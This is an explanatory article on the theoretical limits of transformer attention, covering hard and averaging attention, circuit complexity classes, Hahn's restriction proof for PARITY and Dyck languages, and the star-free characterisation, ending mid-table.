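# What transformers cannot compute in one pass: the limits of hard and averaging attention

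## Attention as selecting or averaging, and the tasks used to test it

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) into a prediction, usually of the next token. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly every large language model now uses it. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers of the network, and it produces one output token. Since about 2019, computer scientists have been proving which problems a transformer can and cannot solve in a single forward pass. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first formal limits. Several surveys now cover this work, the newest by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

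Most of these theorems concern expressivity, which means what some setting of the weights can compute, whether or not training would find that setting. An impossibility theorem therefore applies to every trained model that fits its assumptions, while a possibility theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

### Inside one layer

The input 0110 has n = 4 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is called the model's width. It computes this vector by adding an embedding of the token to an encoding of its position. Without the position encoding, an unmasked transformer would treat 0110 and 1010 alike, since both contain two 0s and two 1s and both end in 0. The original design encodes positions with sines and cosines. Theorists also allow simpler encodings, such as i/n or (−1)ⁱ for position i, and some results depend on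 that choice.

Next comes attention. The layer multiplies the vector of each token by three weight matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j together settle how much i draws from j, and the value of j is the information that then travels. The score of the pair is a scaled dot product,

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m,

where m is the length of the query and key vectors. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A weighting function turns the n scores of token i into n weights, none negative, that sum to 1. Token i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

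One set of query, key and value matrices makes up a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs to each token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the vector. The same network runs at every token and takes only that token's vector as input, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

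Real models also rescale the vectors between these steps. This layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Some constructions need ε = 0 because the model can then amplify a tiny difference between two vectors to full size, whereas a positive ε limits the amplification to a fixed factor.

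Models that generate text add a causal mask, which sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Only the last token can draw on the whole input, so the model computes its answer from that token's final vector. Anything the answer depends on must affect the d numbers in that vector. For a yes-or-no question, a linear function followed by a squashing function turns the vector into a probability, and the model accepts if the probability is at least one half.

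The number of layers, L, is fixed for a given model, while the input length, n, varies. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a transformer can process inputs of any length, as can a finite automaton, the simplest machine in computing theory. But an automaton takes one step per symbol, whereas a transformer with 50 layers performs 50 rounds of attention whether the input has ten tokens or a million. Each round does more work on the longer input, but does it all in parallel. Most of the limits come from this mismatch between a fixed number of sequential rounds and an input that can keep growing.

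### Three ways to turn scores into weights

Fix one token and write s₁, …, sₙ for the scores it gives to the n tokens. Let M be the set of positions that share the highest score, and |M| the number of positions in it. The theory works with three weighting functions:

- Soft attention, which real models use, sets αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). This is the softmax function.
- Unique hard attention sets αⱼ = 1 if j is the first position in M, and 0 otherwise.
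- Average-hard attention, also called saturated attention, sets αⱼ = 1/|M| if j is in M, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the scores are (2, 2, 0, 1). Their exponentials are about 7.39, 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 18.50, gives the soft weights. The last column of the table shows what the head returns if the four values are the bits 1, 0, 0, 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Head returns |
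|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unique hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average-hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The difference is clearest when all the scores are equal, which happens if the query matrix is zero. Soft and average-hard attention then both return the average of the values, which is the number of 1s in the input divided by n, here 0.5. Unique hard attention returns only the first of the four bits.

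Soft attention approaches average-hard attention as the scores grow large. Multiplying the four scores by 10 makes softmax put 0.49999 on each of the first two tokens, about 0.00002 on the fourth and almost nothing on the third. But at any finite scale, softmax gives every unmasked token a positive weight.

Hahn broke ties in favor of the first position, and noted that his proof also works with other rules, such as a random choice. The lecture notes *Transformers with unique-hard attention* (2024) study a version in which ties go to the last position and each token attends only to strictly earlier tokens. Some papers use "hard attention" for the unique version and others for the averaging version, so two theorems about "hard attention" can seem to contradict each other when they concern different models.

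Researchers study these idealisations, which nobody deploys, partly because they make proofs possible. A head that reads one token is a discrete object, so it can be analysed with logic and circuit theory. There is also some empirical support, as Hahn cited studies of trained models in which attention often concentrates on one or a few positions. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) argues that the averaging version describes real models better, because several pretrained models come close to it and because trained transformers do count by spreading their attention evenly, which unique hard attention rules out. On that evidence, a limit proved only for unique hard attention is weak grounds for predicting what a real model will fail at.

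Pure averaging is also limited, because a model whose heads can only take uniform averages has no direct way to retrieve a particular token by its content. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do and concluded that a good theory has to capture both soft attention and content-dependent retrieval.

### What counts as computing a task

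Theorists usually pose a task as a formal language, which is a set of strings. The model should accept the strings in the set and reject all others. To compute the task, a single transformer with fixed weights must classify every string correctly, whatever its length.

The task must cover inputs of every length, because a transformer can memorise any task with a maximum length. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of 20 bits has an even number of 1s. Attention can gather all 20 bits into one vector, one bit per entry, and the feed-forward network can have one hidden unit for each string it should accept, which switches on only for that string. This takes 524,288 hidden units, which is impractical, but the model is correct. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a cap on length makes every language finite, so many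 distinctions between classes of languages disappear.

An obvious objection is that real models have a maximum input length. Strobl and colleagues reply that this maximum keeps growing, and that some predicted failures appear at modest lengths. For example, transformers failed to learn to tell whether the number of 1s is even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The second point is shaky, since a failure to learn may come from training rather than limited expressivity. The better defence is that any particular transformer covered by an impossibility theorem goes wrong at some finite input length, though theorems differ greatly in how much we can learn from them about that length.

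Proving a limit also requires a cap on precision, the number of bits used for each number inside the model. Merrill and colleagues showed that if the numbers are arbitrary fractions and the per-token functions are close to unrestricted, average-hard attention can recognise every language, including those that no computer can decide. The construction packs the whole input into one number. It assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, … to the positions, and each position that holds a 1 contributes one over its prime. For the input 101, the sum is 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The denominator is 2 × 5, so the first and third bits are 1 and the second is 0. A single averaging head computes this sum divided by the input length n, and the function at one token can then look up whether the input belongs to the language. When Merrill and colleagues allowed only fractions whose denominators are powers of two, a stand-in for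 the floating-point numbers in real computers, the packing failed because each vector could hold only a number of bits proportional to log n.

Too little precision understates what transformers can compute. With eight bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/256, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over a thousand tokens gives each of them a weight that rounds to zero. Most theorems therefore assume log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length n. That is enough to count to n or give each position its own label, and the number of bits grows slowly, with 20 bits sufficing for a million tokens. Log precision leaves some details unspecified, such as whether a model rounds after each addition or only once at the end of a sum. Strobl and colleagues list the effect of such choices on expressivity as a question for future research.

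Width must also be limited, for much the same reason. A vector with n entries could hold the entire input, leaving the feed-forward network to solve the whole problem. Some theorems keep the width constant, while others let it grow slowly or polynomially with n, and a result for one of these cases may not hold for another. Some authors, including Kolaitis and Sengupta, use "width" for the product of the number of heads, the vector length d and the precision. This is roughly how many bits one token can take in per layer, which is what matters in arguments about communication.

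### The test tasks

A handful of small tasks recur throughout the literature. Each isolates one demand on the model, and each is trivial for an ordinary program.

PARITY is the task of deciding whether a bit string has an even number of 1s. The answer is yes for 0110 and no for 0111. Some papers define it with an odd number instead, which only swaps the answers. Flipping any bit flips the answer, so the model must take every token into account. An automaton with two states solves the task by switching state at each 1. The same problem appears in language as nested negation. Whether "it is not true that it is not true that…" asserts or denies the statement that follows depends on whether the number of nots is even or odd. Hahn proved that transformers with unique hard attention cannot compute PARITY.

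MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether more than half the bits in a string are 1. The answer is yes for 01101 and no for 0101. Here too the model needs the whole input, but most single-bit flips don't change the answer, because one bit matters only when the number of 1s is close to half the length. An averaging head computes the fraction of 1s directly, and the model then compares it with 0.5.

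The Dyck languages consist of correctly nested brackets, and Dyck-k uses k kinds of bracket. With one kind, (()()) is correct and )( is not, although it has as many opening as closing brackets. A single counter is enough to recognize Dyck-1. It goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and the string is correct if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. With two kinds, counting each kind separately is not enough, because the string ([)] passes even though its brackets cross. The model must instead match each closing bracket with the right opening one, which may be far back. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language, the class that linguists use to model nested phrases, can be derived from a Dyck language by simple operations. Researchers also study versions with a maximum nesting depth, which are much easier.

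The S₅ word problem is a state-tracking task. S₅ is the set of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The input is a list of rearrangements, and the task is to decide whether carrying them out in order returns every object to its starting place. For example, with three objects, let r move the first object to the second place, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The list r, r, r restores the original order, but r, r does not. With five objects, an automaton with 120 states can solve the problem easily, keeping track of all five by taking one step per rearrangement.

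In indexed lookup, the model receives a list and a position and must return the item at that position. For the list 7, 4, 9, 2 and position 3, the answer is 9. This is the task best suited to attention, because the query encodes "position 3", the key of the third item matches it, and one head retrieves the value.

Function composition chains such lookups. The input holds tables for two functions f and g, and the task is to find g(f(x)). For example, if a table of enemies contains "Ann: Bob" and a table of children contains "Bob: Eve", then the child of the enemy of Ann is Eve. The task is difficult because the entry needed from the second table depends on the result of the first lookup. Longer chains of k functions raise the question of whether k lookups need k layers. Strobl and colleagues also use the phrase "the child of the enemy of Ann" to connect the S₅ word problem with ordinary language,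 since "the child of" acts roughly like a rearrangement of the people under discussion.

### Circuits as a yardstick

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to place these tasks on one scale. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops that takes n bits and returns one. Its size is the number of gates, its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, and the fan-in of a gate is the number of wires that enter it. Depth corresponds to time on an idealised parallel machine. The comparison works because a transformer can be unrolled into a circuit for any given n. Each layer becomes a few levels of gates, so a constant number of layers gives a constant depth. Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a task requires a family with one circuit for every n. Theorists mostly use three classes of tasks, all solvable by circuits whose size grows at most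 polynomially in n.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant | AND, OR, NOT, with any fan-in |
| TC⁰ | constant | the same, plus majority gates |
| NC¹ | proportional to log n | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT |

A circuit family could have an unrelated circuit for each input length n, so it could "solve" even some undecidable problems by having the answer for each n built into the wiring. Uniformity rules this out by requiring a simple procedure that, given n, describes the n-th circuit.

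PARITY shows how the classes differ. Two levels of AND and OR gates can compute it by listing every string with an even number of 1s, but the list grows exponentially and has about 6 × 10²⁹ entries for 100 bits. In the early 1980s, Miklós Ajtai, and independently Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, proved that PARITY lies outside AC⁰, so no constant number of levels of these gates can compute it at polynomial size. Majority gates can. With extra constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the bits are 1, for any k. Four bits have even parity if they fail the test for 1, pass the test for 2 but fail the test for 3, or pass the test for 4. The same method works for every n at constant depth, so PARITY is in TC⁰. MAJORITY must also lie outside AC⁰, because otherwise AC⁰ circuits could replace the majority gates in this construction and compute PARITY.

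NC¹ circuits have no large gates, but their depth can grow logarithmically with the input length. They can compute PARITY with a tree that combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 1,024 bits to one in ten rounds. The same tree solves the S₅ word problem, because neighbouring rearrangements can be merged in any grouping and merging two of them is a lookup in a finite table. The tree needs more levels as the input grows, but a constant-depth network has a fixed number of them.

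The known inclusions are AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹. The first is strict by the theorem that PARITY is not in AC⁰. The second is widely believed to be strict, but this is unproven, and *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) calls it a 40-year-old open problem. The S₅ word problem is in TC⁰, and so solvable at constant depth with majority gates, if and only if TC⁰ = NC¹.

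## Why a transformer that selects single tokens ends up ignoring most of its input

The proof that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute PARITY fixes some of the input bits in advance, which simplifies the circuit. Hahn adapted this idea to transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head reads exactly one token. For every such transformer and every fraction C below 1, if the input length n is large enough, some tokens can be fixed so that at least Cn tokens stay free but the output depends on at most c of the free ones. The number c may depend on the transformer and on C, but it does not grow with n. If c is 500 when C is 0.9, then at least nine-tenths of the tokens in a long enough input stay free, but at most 500 of those affect the output.

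### Locking a head

A transformer with one layer and one head might score every 1 above every 0 and break ties to the left. The head then reads the first 1 in the string, so many different bits can affect which token it reads. But if the first bit is fixed to 1, the head reads the first token from every position, whatever the other n − 1 bits are. The model computes its answer from the last token's vector, which now depends only on the fixed first bit and the last token itself, so at most one of the n − 1 free bits can affect the answer. If the layer has another head that scores 0s above 1s, also fixing the second bit to 0 makes that head always read the second token.

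When scores depend on position, more bits have to be fixed. Suppose that at each position the head reads the nearest 1 at or before that position. A fixed 1 at the start of the string no longer helps, because any later 1 scores higher. But if every hundredth bit is a fixed 1, the head never reads further back than the last hundred tokens. Then 99% of the bits are still free, but the head at any one position depends on at most 99 of them, a constant limit like the one in the theorem.

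*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why it takes a proof to show that a few heads reading one token each must miss most of a long input. A single head can compute the AND of n bits by looking for a 0 and reading it if there is one. The head reads only one token, but every bit can matter because the whole input determines which token that is. The proof has to show that fixing a small share of the tokens can always remove this influence.

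### Where the method comes from

Circuit theorists call such a choice of fixed inputs a restriction. It labels each input 0, 1 or \*, where \* marks an input that stays free. Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) used restrictions in their proof about PARITY in *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*. Bella Subbotovskaya had used them earlier to shrink logical formulas, as the blog post *priming random restrictions* (2021) recounts. PARITY suits the method because a restriction simplifies the circuit but still leaves it to compute either PARITY of the free inputs or its opposite.

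They argue by contradiction, supposing that d is the smallest depth at which polynomial-size circuits compute PARITY. They leave each of the n inputs free with probability 1/√n and set the others to 0 or 1 at random. An OR gate that reads many inputs almost certainly receives a 1, which fixes its output, while one that reads few inputs keeps only a few free inputs. For large n, some such restriction therefore shrinks every gate in the bottom level to a bounded size, and another random restriction does the same for the level above. They can then rewrite each AND of ORs as an OR of ANDs with only a constant increase in size. The rewritten gates merge with the next level up, leaving a circuit of depth d − 1 that still computes PARITY on the free inputs, which contradicts the choice of d.

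Each of these restrictions leaves only about √n inputs free, whereas Hahn's leave a constant share. One reason to expect the difference is that a transformer has a fixed number of heads per position, so its number of heads grows only linearly with n, while a polynomial-size circuit may have n² or n¹⁰ gates. Chaudhuri and Radhakrishnan (1996), in *Deterministic Restrictions in Circuit Complexity*, proved that a circuit with S gates and depth d can be forced to output a constant by fixing at most 5·S^(1 − 1/4ᵈ) inputs, which is a vanishing share of the input when S is proportional to n. Their procedure begins by fixing whatever feeds too many gates, and Hahn's proof has a similar step. But the circuit proofs did not seem to carry over to networks whose internal values are real numbers, so Hahn devised a new way to find restrictions.

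### Removing one layer at a time

The proof removes the transformer's layers one at a time, starting with the lowest, until no attention is left. The starting vectors are the vectors that enter the lowest remaining layer. In the original model, each starting vector depends on one input bit. After a removal, each depends on several, so the proof tracks c, the largest number of input bits that any starting vector depends on.

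Hahn's Depth Reduction Lemma describes one removal. Suppose a model has L layers with H heads each, its starting vectors depend on at most c bits, and at least Cn bits are free. For any C′ smaller than C, one can fix more bits, leaving at least C′n free, so that a model with L − 1 layers computes the same function of the free bits. Each starting vector of the new model depends on at most

c(2ᶜ·k·H + 1)

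bits. Here k is a whole number that must be large enough for the proof to work, but need not grow with n.

To lock a head at position i in general, we start with its query. The query comes from the starting vector at i, which depends on at most c bits and so has at most 2ᶜ possible values. For each value, we rank every position j by the highest score it could receive under any setting of the free bits. If a position attains its highest possible score, the head cannot read any position ranked below it. Fixing the bits that determine one highly ranked position's score, of which there are at most c, is therefore enough to rule out every position ranked below it for that query value.

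Starting from the top of the ranking, Hahn lists k positions, each of which depends on at least one input bit that no other listed position depends on. The positions skipped for failing this test depend only on bits that the listed positions already depend on. Once a listed position attains its highest possible score, only the bits that the listed positions depend on can affect what the head reads for that query value.

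The layer has Hn heads, so locking them one by one would use up far too many bits. The proof instead locks many at a time, in three stages.

In stage 1, Hahn fixes the bits that feed too many starting vectors, giving them arbitrary values. Each of the n starting vectors depends on at most c bits, so there are at most cn links between bits and vectors. If c = 2, at most 1% of the bits can feed more than 200 vectors each, since otherwise there would be more than 2n links. Every bit still free after this stage affects a limited number of vectors.

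Stage 2 deals with positions that appear on too many shortlists. Suppose a position is on the shortlists of more than 2ᶜ·k·H unlocked heads. Its vector has at most 2ᶜ possible values, so at least one value gives the position its highest score for more than kH of those heads. Fixing the vector to that value takes at most c bits and locks more than kH pairs of a head and a query value. There are at most 2ᶜ·H·n such pairs, so Hahn needs to do this at most 2ᶜ·n/k times, using at most c·2ᶜ·n/k bits. Choosing a large enough k makes this as small a share of the input as desired.

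Stage 3 locks the remaining heads by fixing bits at random. Each free bit stays free with probability 1 − q, and otherwise becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. A position on a head's shortlist then attains its highest score with probability at least (q/2)ᶜ. The head stays unlocked only if all k positions on its shortlist fail to do so. Because stage 1 limited the overlap between vectors, a constant fraction of these failures are independent, so the probability that all k positions fail falls exponentially as k grows. With c = 1, q = 0.1 and 1,000 independent positions, this probability is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

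Even such a small chance is not enough by itself, because the number of heads grows with n, and on a long enough input a typical random draw would leave some head unlocked. Hahn therefore uses the Lovász Local Lemma, which says that if each unwanted event is rare enough and depends on only a few of the others, there is a positive probability that none of them occurs, however many there are. Here the unwanted events are heads staying unlocked. After stage 2, each such head shares bits with a number of others that grows only like k², while the chance of failure shrinks exponentially in k, so a large enough k works for every n. Hahn adds one more unwanted event, that the draw fixes too many bits, which is extremely unlikely on long inputs. With positive probability, none of these events occurs, so at least one suitable restriction exists, though the argument doesn't construct it.

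A vector that leaves the layer depends on the c bits that determine its own starting vector. For each of its H heads and each of the 2ᶜ query values, it also depends on at most ck bits that determine the shortlisted vectors. The total, c + H·2ᶜ·c·k, is the lemma's new value of c. These vectors become the starting vectors of a model with one layer fewer, and the process repeats. To leave 90% of the bits free in a two-layer model, each removal can fix about 5% of the bits that were free before it. After the last removal, the final vector is a function of a bounded number of bits.

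Amiri and colleagues extended the lemma to models with a causal mask and to any finite alphabet, whose size replaces the 2 in 2ᶜ. They also pointed out that a single restriction limits every vector in the model, including those in the intermediate layers.

The proof holds for any model width and any numerical precision, and Hahn did not even assume that the model's internal states are vectors. Unlimited precision helps average-hard attention because a head that adds up many tokens can pack the input into one number, but a unique-hard head can't do this because it copies from just one token. The proof does require that unselected tokens contribute nothing. Soft attention gives every token some weight, so Hahn used a separate argument for it. A related effect does occur with soft attention. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025)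 gives an algorithm that can prove, for a particular trained one-layer model, that a fixed string makes the output the same whatever the free tokens are, though its bounds are too loose to be useful for deeper models.

### Which tasks fail and which escape

It follows that the model cannot compute PARITY. When n is large enough that more than c bits are free after the restriction, at least one free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two strings. Pairing all the strings that agree with the fixed bits in this way shows that the model gets exactly half of them wrong. These strings may be a tiny minority, however, so the theorem alone does not show that errors are common. If the restriction fixes 100 bits, a random string agrees with all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

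In the Dyck-1 argument, a restriction might fix the first bracket to a closing one. The string would then be incorrect whatever followed, so a model could ignore the rest and still answer correctly. Hahn avoids this by first fixing the opening 20% of the string to "(" and the final 20% to ")". The lemma then fixes at most another 10% of the positions, all of them in the middle. In a string of 100 brackets, this leaves at least 50 free. Even if the lemma fixes ten brackets to "(", the string can still be completed correctly by setting 20 of the free brackets to "(" and 30 to ")", arranged so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. But for long enough strings, the model's output depends on at most c of the free brackets. Reversing any other free bracket in a correct string makes it incorrect, because the numbers of opening and closing brackets no longer match, yet the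 output stays the same. The model also fails on Dyck languages with more kinds of bracket, because they contain Dyck-1 as a special case.

This argument uses strings whose nesting depth grows in proportion to their length, so it does not apply to shallow nesting. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) adapts the method to brackets nested at most two deep and reaches the weaker conclusion that a hard-attention model needs position encodings whose precision grows at least in proportion to log n.

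The theorem also gives a general test for functions the model cannot compute. After the restriction, the output depends on at most c bits, so fixing those bits too makes it constant. In a long enough string, we can therefore settle the model's answer by fixing an arbitrarily small share of the bits, with suitably chosen positions and values. If fixing a small share of the bits can never settle the correct answer, the model must be wrong on some input. Chaudhuri and Radhakrishnan define the robustness of a function as the largest k for which fixing k bits never settles its value. Robustness is n − 1 for PARITY and about n/2 for MAJORITY, so the model cannot compute MAJORITY either.

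This limit does not rule out languages in which a few symbols can determine the answer. One is 1\*, the set of strings that contain only 1s. A head attends to a 0 if the string has one, and the model then rejects. A restriction that fixes one bit to 0 makes the model ignore everything else, but the correct answer is then "reject" whatever the other bits are. Another such language is aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's. One head attends to the last position, which gives the length of the string. A later head uses the length to check for a b in the first half or an a in the second half, and the model rejects if there is even one.

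The usual ranking of languages in computing theory thus does not predict which ones hard attention can recognise. Hard attention can recognise aⁿbⁿ by searching for one misplaced symbol, although no finite automaton can recognise this language because that would require an unbounded counter. Hard attention fails on PARITY, which an automaton with only two states can recognise.

### How long the input must be

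The limit on the number of bits that matter is useful only if it is smaller than the number of free bits. The expression c(2ᶜ·k·H + 1) has c in an exponent, so each removed layer makes the limit vastly larger. The table starts from c = 1 and applies the expression repeatedly with the same k.

| | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, H = 1 | 3 | 27 | 3.6 billion |
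| k = 10, H = 1 | 21 | 440 million | a number with 133 million digits |
| k = 10, H = 8 | 161 | about 4 × 10⁵² | a number with about 10⁵² digits |

These values of k are much too small for the proof. Stage 2 fixes up to c·2ᶜ·n/k bits. To keep this below 1% of the input, k must be at least 200 for the first layer, and more than 4 billion for the next layer if c has reached 21. The limit grows even faster with a realistic vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens instead of two, k = 10 and H = 8 give a limit of 8 million after one layer.

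For a two-layer model with eight heads, the theorem applies only to inputs longer than about 10⁵² tokens. It proves that every such model fails at PARITY on some finite length, but gives no usable estimate of that length. Models may fail on much shorter inputs, because the figure comes from the proof method rather than from measurements of transformers. Hahn described the results as asymptotic and cautioned that they need not be conclusive evidence of practical limits, since real models may have enough layers and heads for the inputs they receive.

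Much smaller numbers are possible if the restriction may leave fewer bits free. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, studied heads that each select a fixed number s of tokens, which includes unique hard attention as the case s = 1. Consider a first-layer head, and list every possible pair of a token and its bit in order of score. Now go down the list while a random restriction fixes most of the bits. About half the time, a fixed bit has the value on the list, and that token permanently takes up one of the head's s places. Once all the places are taken, nothing further down can get in. The head is therefore unlikely to meet many free bits before its selection is settled. To cover all the heads at once, one has to allow for about log n free bits, and Ding proves that reading at most

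H(s + 10 log₂(nH))

free bits is always enough to determine any vector. With one head that selects one token and an input of a million bits, this is about 200.

In exchange, the restriction leaves only about one bit in 160 free after the first layer, and each later layer divides that number by 160 times the limit above. PARITY requires reading every free bit, so the model must fail once more bits are free than it can read. With one head per layer, this happens at input lengths of about 2.5 billion bits for two layers and about 500 trillion for three. These lengths are still far beyond the context of any current model, but they grow much more slowly with depth than the ones in the table.

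Ding studied the sparse attention that many open-weight models now use to save computation. In DeepSeek-V3.2, each query selects 2,048 tokens from a context of about 128,000. Two layers that each gather 2,048 tokens can reach about four million, so PARITY is no obstacle at that scale. Ding therefore used Andreev's function, in which the parities of several blocks of bits spell out an address and the model must return the bit stored there in a table. Full attention can do this in two layers. Sparse attention with L layers, in which each query selects s of n tokens, does barely better than guessing on random inputs when s is between n^(1/L) and n^(1/(L−1)), provided that L and the number of selecting heads stay constant and the vectors hold few bits.

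Ding suggests that this limit might help explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones since mid-2026. The evidence is a coincidence in timing, and the mathematics gives the idea little support. In Ding's own constructions, three layers that select 2,048 tokens each can compute Andreev's function exactly for tables of up to about four million bits, and deployed models have dozens of layers.

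## Exactly which languages hard attention can recognise

Hahn's theorem gives a way to show that hard attention fails on a particular task. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) gives an upper bound on the whole class of languages that unique hard attention can recognise. It proves that AC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with unique hard attention, so every language that such a model recognises is in AC⁰.

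### From attention to gates

A circuit works on bits, while the numbers inside the model may be arbitrary. But a head copies from only one token, so few different vectors can arise. Hao and colleagues rewrite the model so that each token carries a record of everything it has read. The record starts as a triple of the token's symbol, its position and the input length n. Each layer then appends the H records that its heads select. The original vector is a function of this record, so the rewritten model can compute the same scores and the same answer. The triple takes about 2 log₂ n bits, plus a few for the symbol, and each layer multiplies the length by H + 1. After k layers, the record has about

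2(H + 1)ᵏ log₂ n

bits. With one head and a thousand tokens, that is about 20 bits at the start and 80 after two layers. The scores can be any real numbers, but only their order matters, so Hao and colleagues replace each score with its rank among all the scores possible at that layer. The rank also fits into a number of bits proportional to log n.

A function of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs. A small circuit can therefore compute it from a list, with one AND gate for each input that should give a 1 and an OR gate that combines them. To simulate a head at position i, the full circuit works as follows:

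1. For every position j, a list circuit computes the score that i gives to j.
2. For every pair of positions j and j′, another list circuit outputs 1 if j scores at least as high as j′.
3. An AND gate combines these results over all j′. It outputs 1 only if j has the highest score.
4. A second AND gate checks that no earlier position also has the highest score, which leaves exactly one winner.
5. AND gates combine each position's record with its result from step 4, which turns every record except the winner's into zeros. OR gates then merge them all into the selected record.

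This adds eleven levels of gates per layer, however long the input is. The method does not work for average-hard attention, because an average over an arbitrary subset of the tokens can take exponentially many values.

PARITY and MAJORITY are outside AC⁰, so hard attention cannot compute them. For Dyck-1, Hao and colleagues use another task outside AC⁰, deciding whether a string has equally many 0s and 1s. They write each 0 as "(" and each 1 as ")", then add n opening brackets in front and n closing brackets behind, where n is the string's length. For example, 1100 becomes (((( ))(( )))). The extra opening brackets keep the count from dropping below zero, so the brackets balance exactly when the string has equally many 0s and 1s. An AC⁰ circuit for Dyck-1 would therefore also solve the counting task, so no such circuit exists and hard attention cannot recognise Dyck-1 either.

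Hard attention recognises strictly less than AC⁰, because Hahn's theorem rules out some tasks that AC⁰ circuits can solve. One is approximate majority, where the answer must be yes if at least two-thirds of the bits are 1 and no if at most one-third are, and can be either in between. Fixing a tenth of the bits cannot settle the answer, because the rest could all be 1s or all be 0s, so hard attention cannot solve the task. Ryvkin (2025), in *Comparison of different Unique hard attention transformer models by the formal languages*, credits this observation to Pablo Barceló and colleagues.

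The circuit proof is no more useful than Hahn's for predicting when a real model will fail. With two layers of eight heads, the final record has about 162 log₂ n bits, and the circuit that lists its values may need n¹⁶² gates. For inputs shorter than about 1,700 bits, a circuit can compute PARITY with fewer gates than that by listing every even string, so the theorem cannot rule out the model computing PARITY at those lengths.

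### The star-free languages

In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) proved the result in the title for models without position encodings in which each token attends only to strictly earlier tokens and ties go to the rightmost one. A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols by joining strings end to end, taking unions and taking complements (all the strings that are not in a language), without the star operation, which repeats a pattern any number of times.

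Some languages that are usually written with a star can be written with complements instead. For example, (ab)\*, which consists of ab repeated any number of times, contains exactly the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and never have two equal symbols in a row. This is not possible for (aa)\*, the strings made up of an even number of a's, or for PARITY.

Two kinds of logic describe the same class. In first-order logic, variables stand for positions, Q_b(x) means that position x holds a b, and x < y means that x comes before y. Take the strings that end in a #, then any number of b's, then another #. If x is the last position, the formula is

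Q_#(x) ∧ ∃y < x (Q_#(y) ∧ ∀z (y < z < x → Q_b(z))).

Linear temporal logic has no variables, and each formula is true or false at a given position. Its main operator is "since". The formula φ since ψ is true at position i if ψ is true at some earlier position j and φ is true everywhere strictly between j and i. The example becomes

Q_# ∧ (Q_b since Q_#),

evaluated at the last position. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that the two logics are equally expressive.

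One attention head can compute "since". Go left from position i to the first place where φ is false or ψ is true. If ψ is true there, the whole formula is true at i. If not, φ is false there, and this break rules out any earlier match. So the head gives a score of 1 to positions where φ is false or ψ is true, gives 0 to the rest, and reads whether ψ is true at the rightmost winner. In the example, every symbol except b scores 1. On the string #ba#b#, the head works like this:

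| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | # | b | a | # | b | # |
| Position the head reads | none | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Q_b since Q_# | false | true | true | false | true | true |
| Whole formula | false | false | false | false | false | true |

The feed-forward networks handle "and", "or" and "not". A "since" nested inside another "since" needs another layer, and Yang and colleagues proved that every extra layer makes new languages recognisable. For example, k layers can recognise the strings that contain k a's in a row once we delete all the c's, but k − 1 layers cannot.

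Translating a transformer into a formula relies on the lack of position encodings. With an alphabet of two symbols, at most 8 different vectors can occur after one layer and at most 80 after two, whatever the input length. A fixed set of formulas can therefore describe which vector each position holds.

Automata give another way to see why PARITY is missing. We can break any automaton for a star-free language into simple parts, in which each symbol either leaves the state unchanged or resets it to one particular state. A head can find a part's current state by reading the most recent symbol that resets it. In the two-state automaton for PARITY, each 1 swaps the states, so the most recent 1 does not determine the current state.

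### Masks and position encodings

Small changes to the model change the class. Yang and colleagues worked out several cases:

| Change to the model | Languages it recognises | Example |
|---|---|---|
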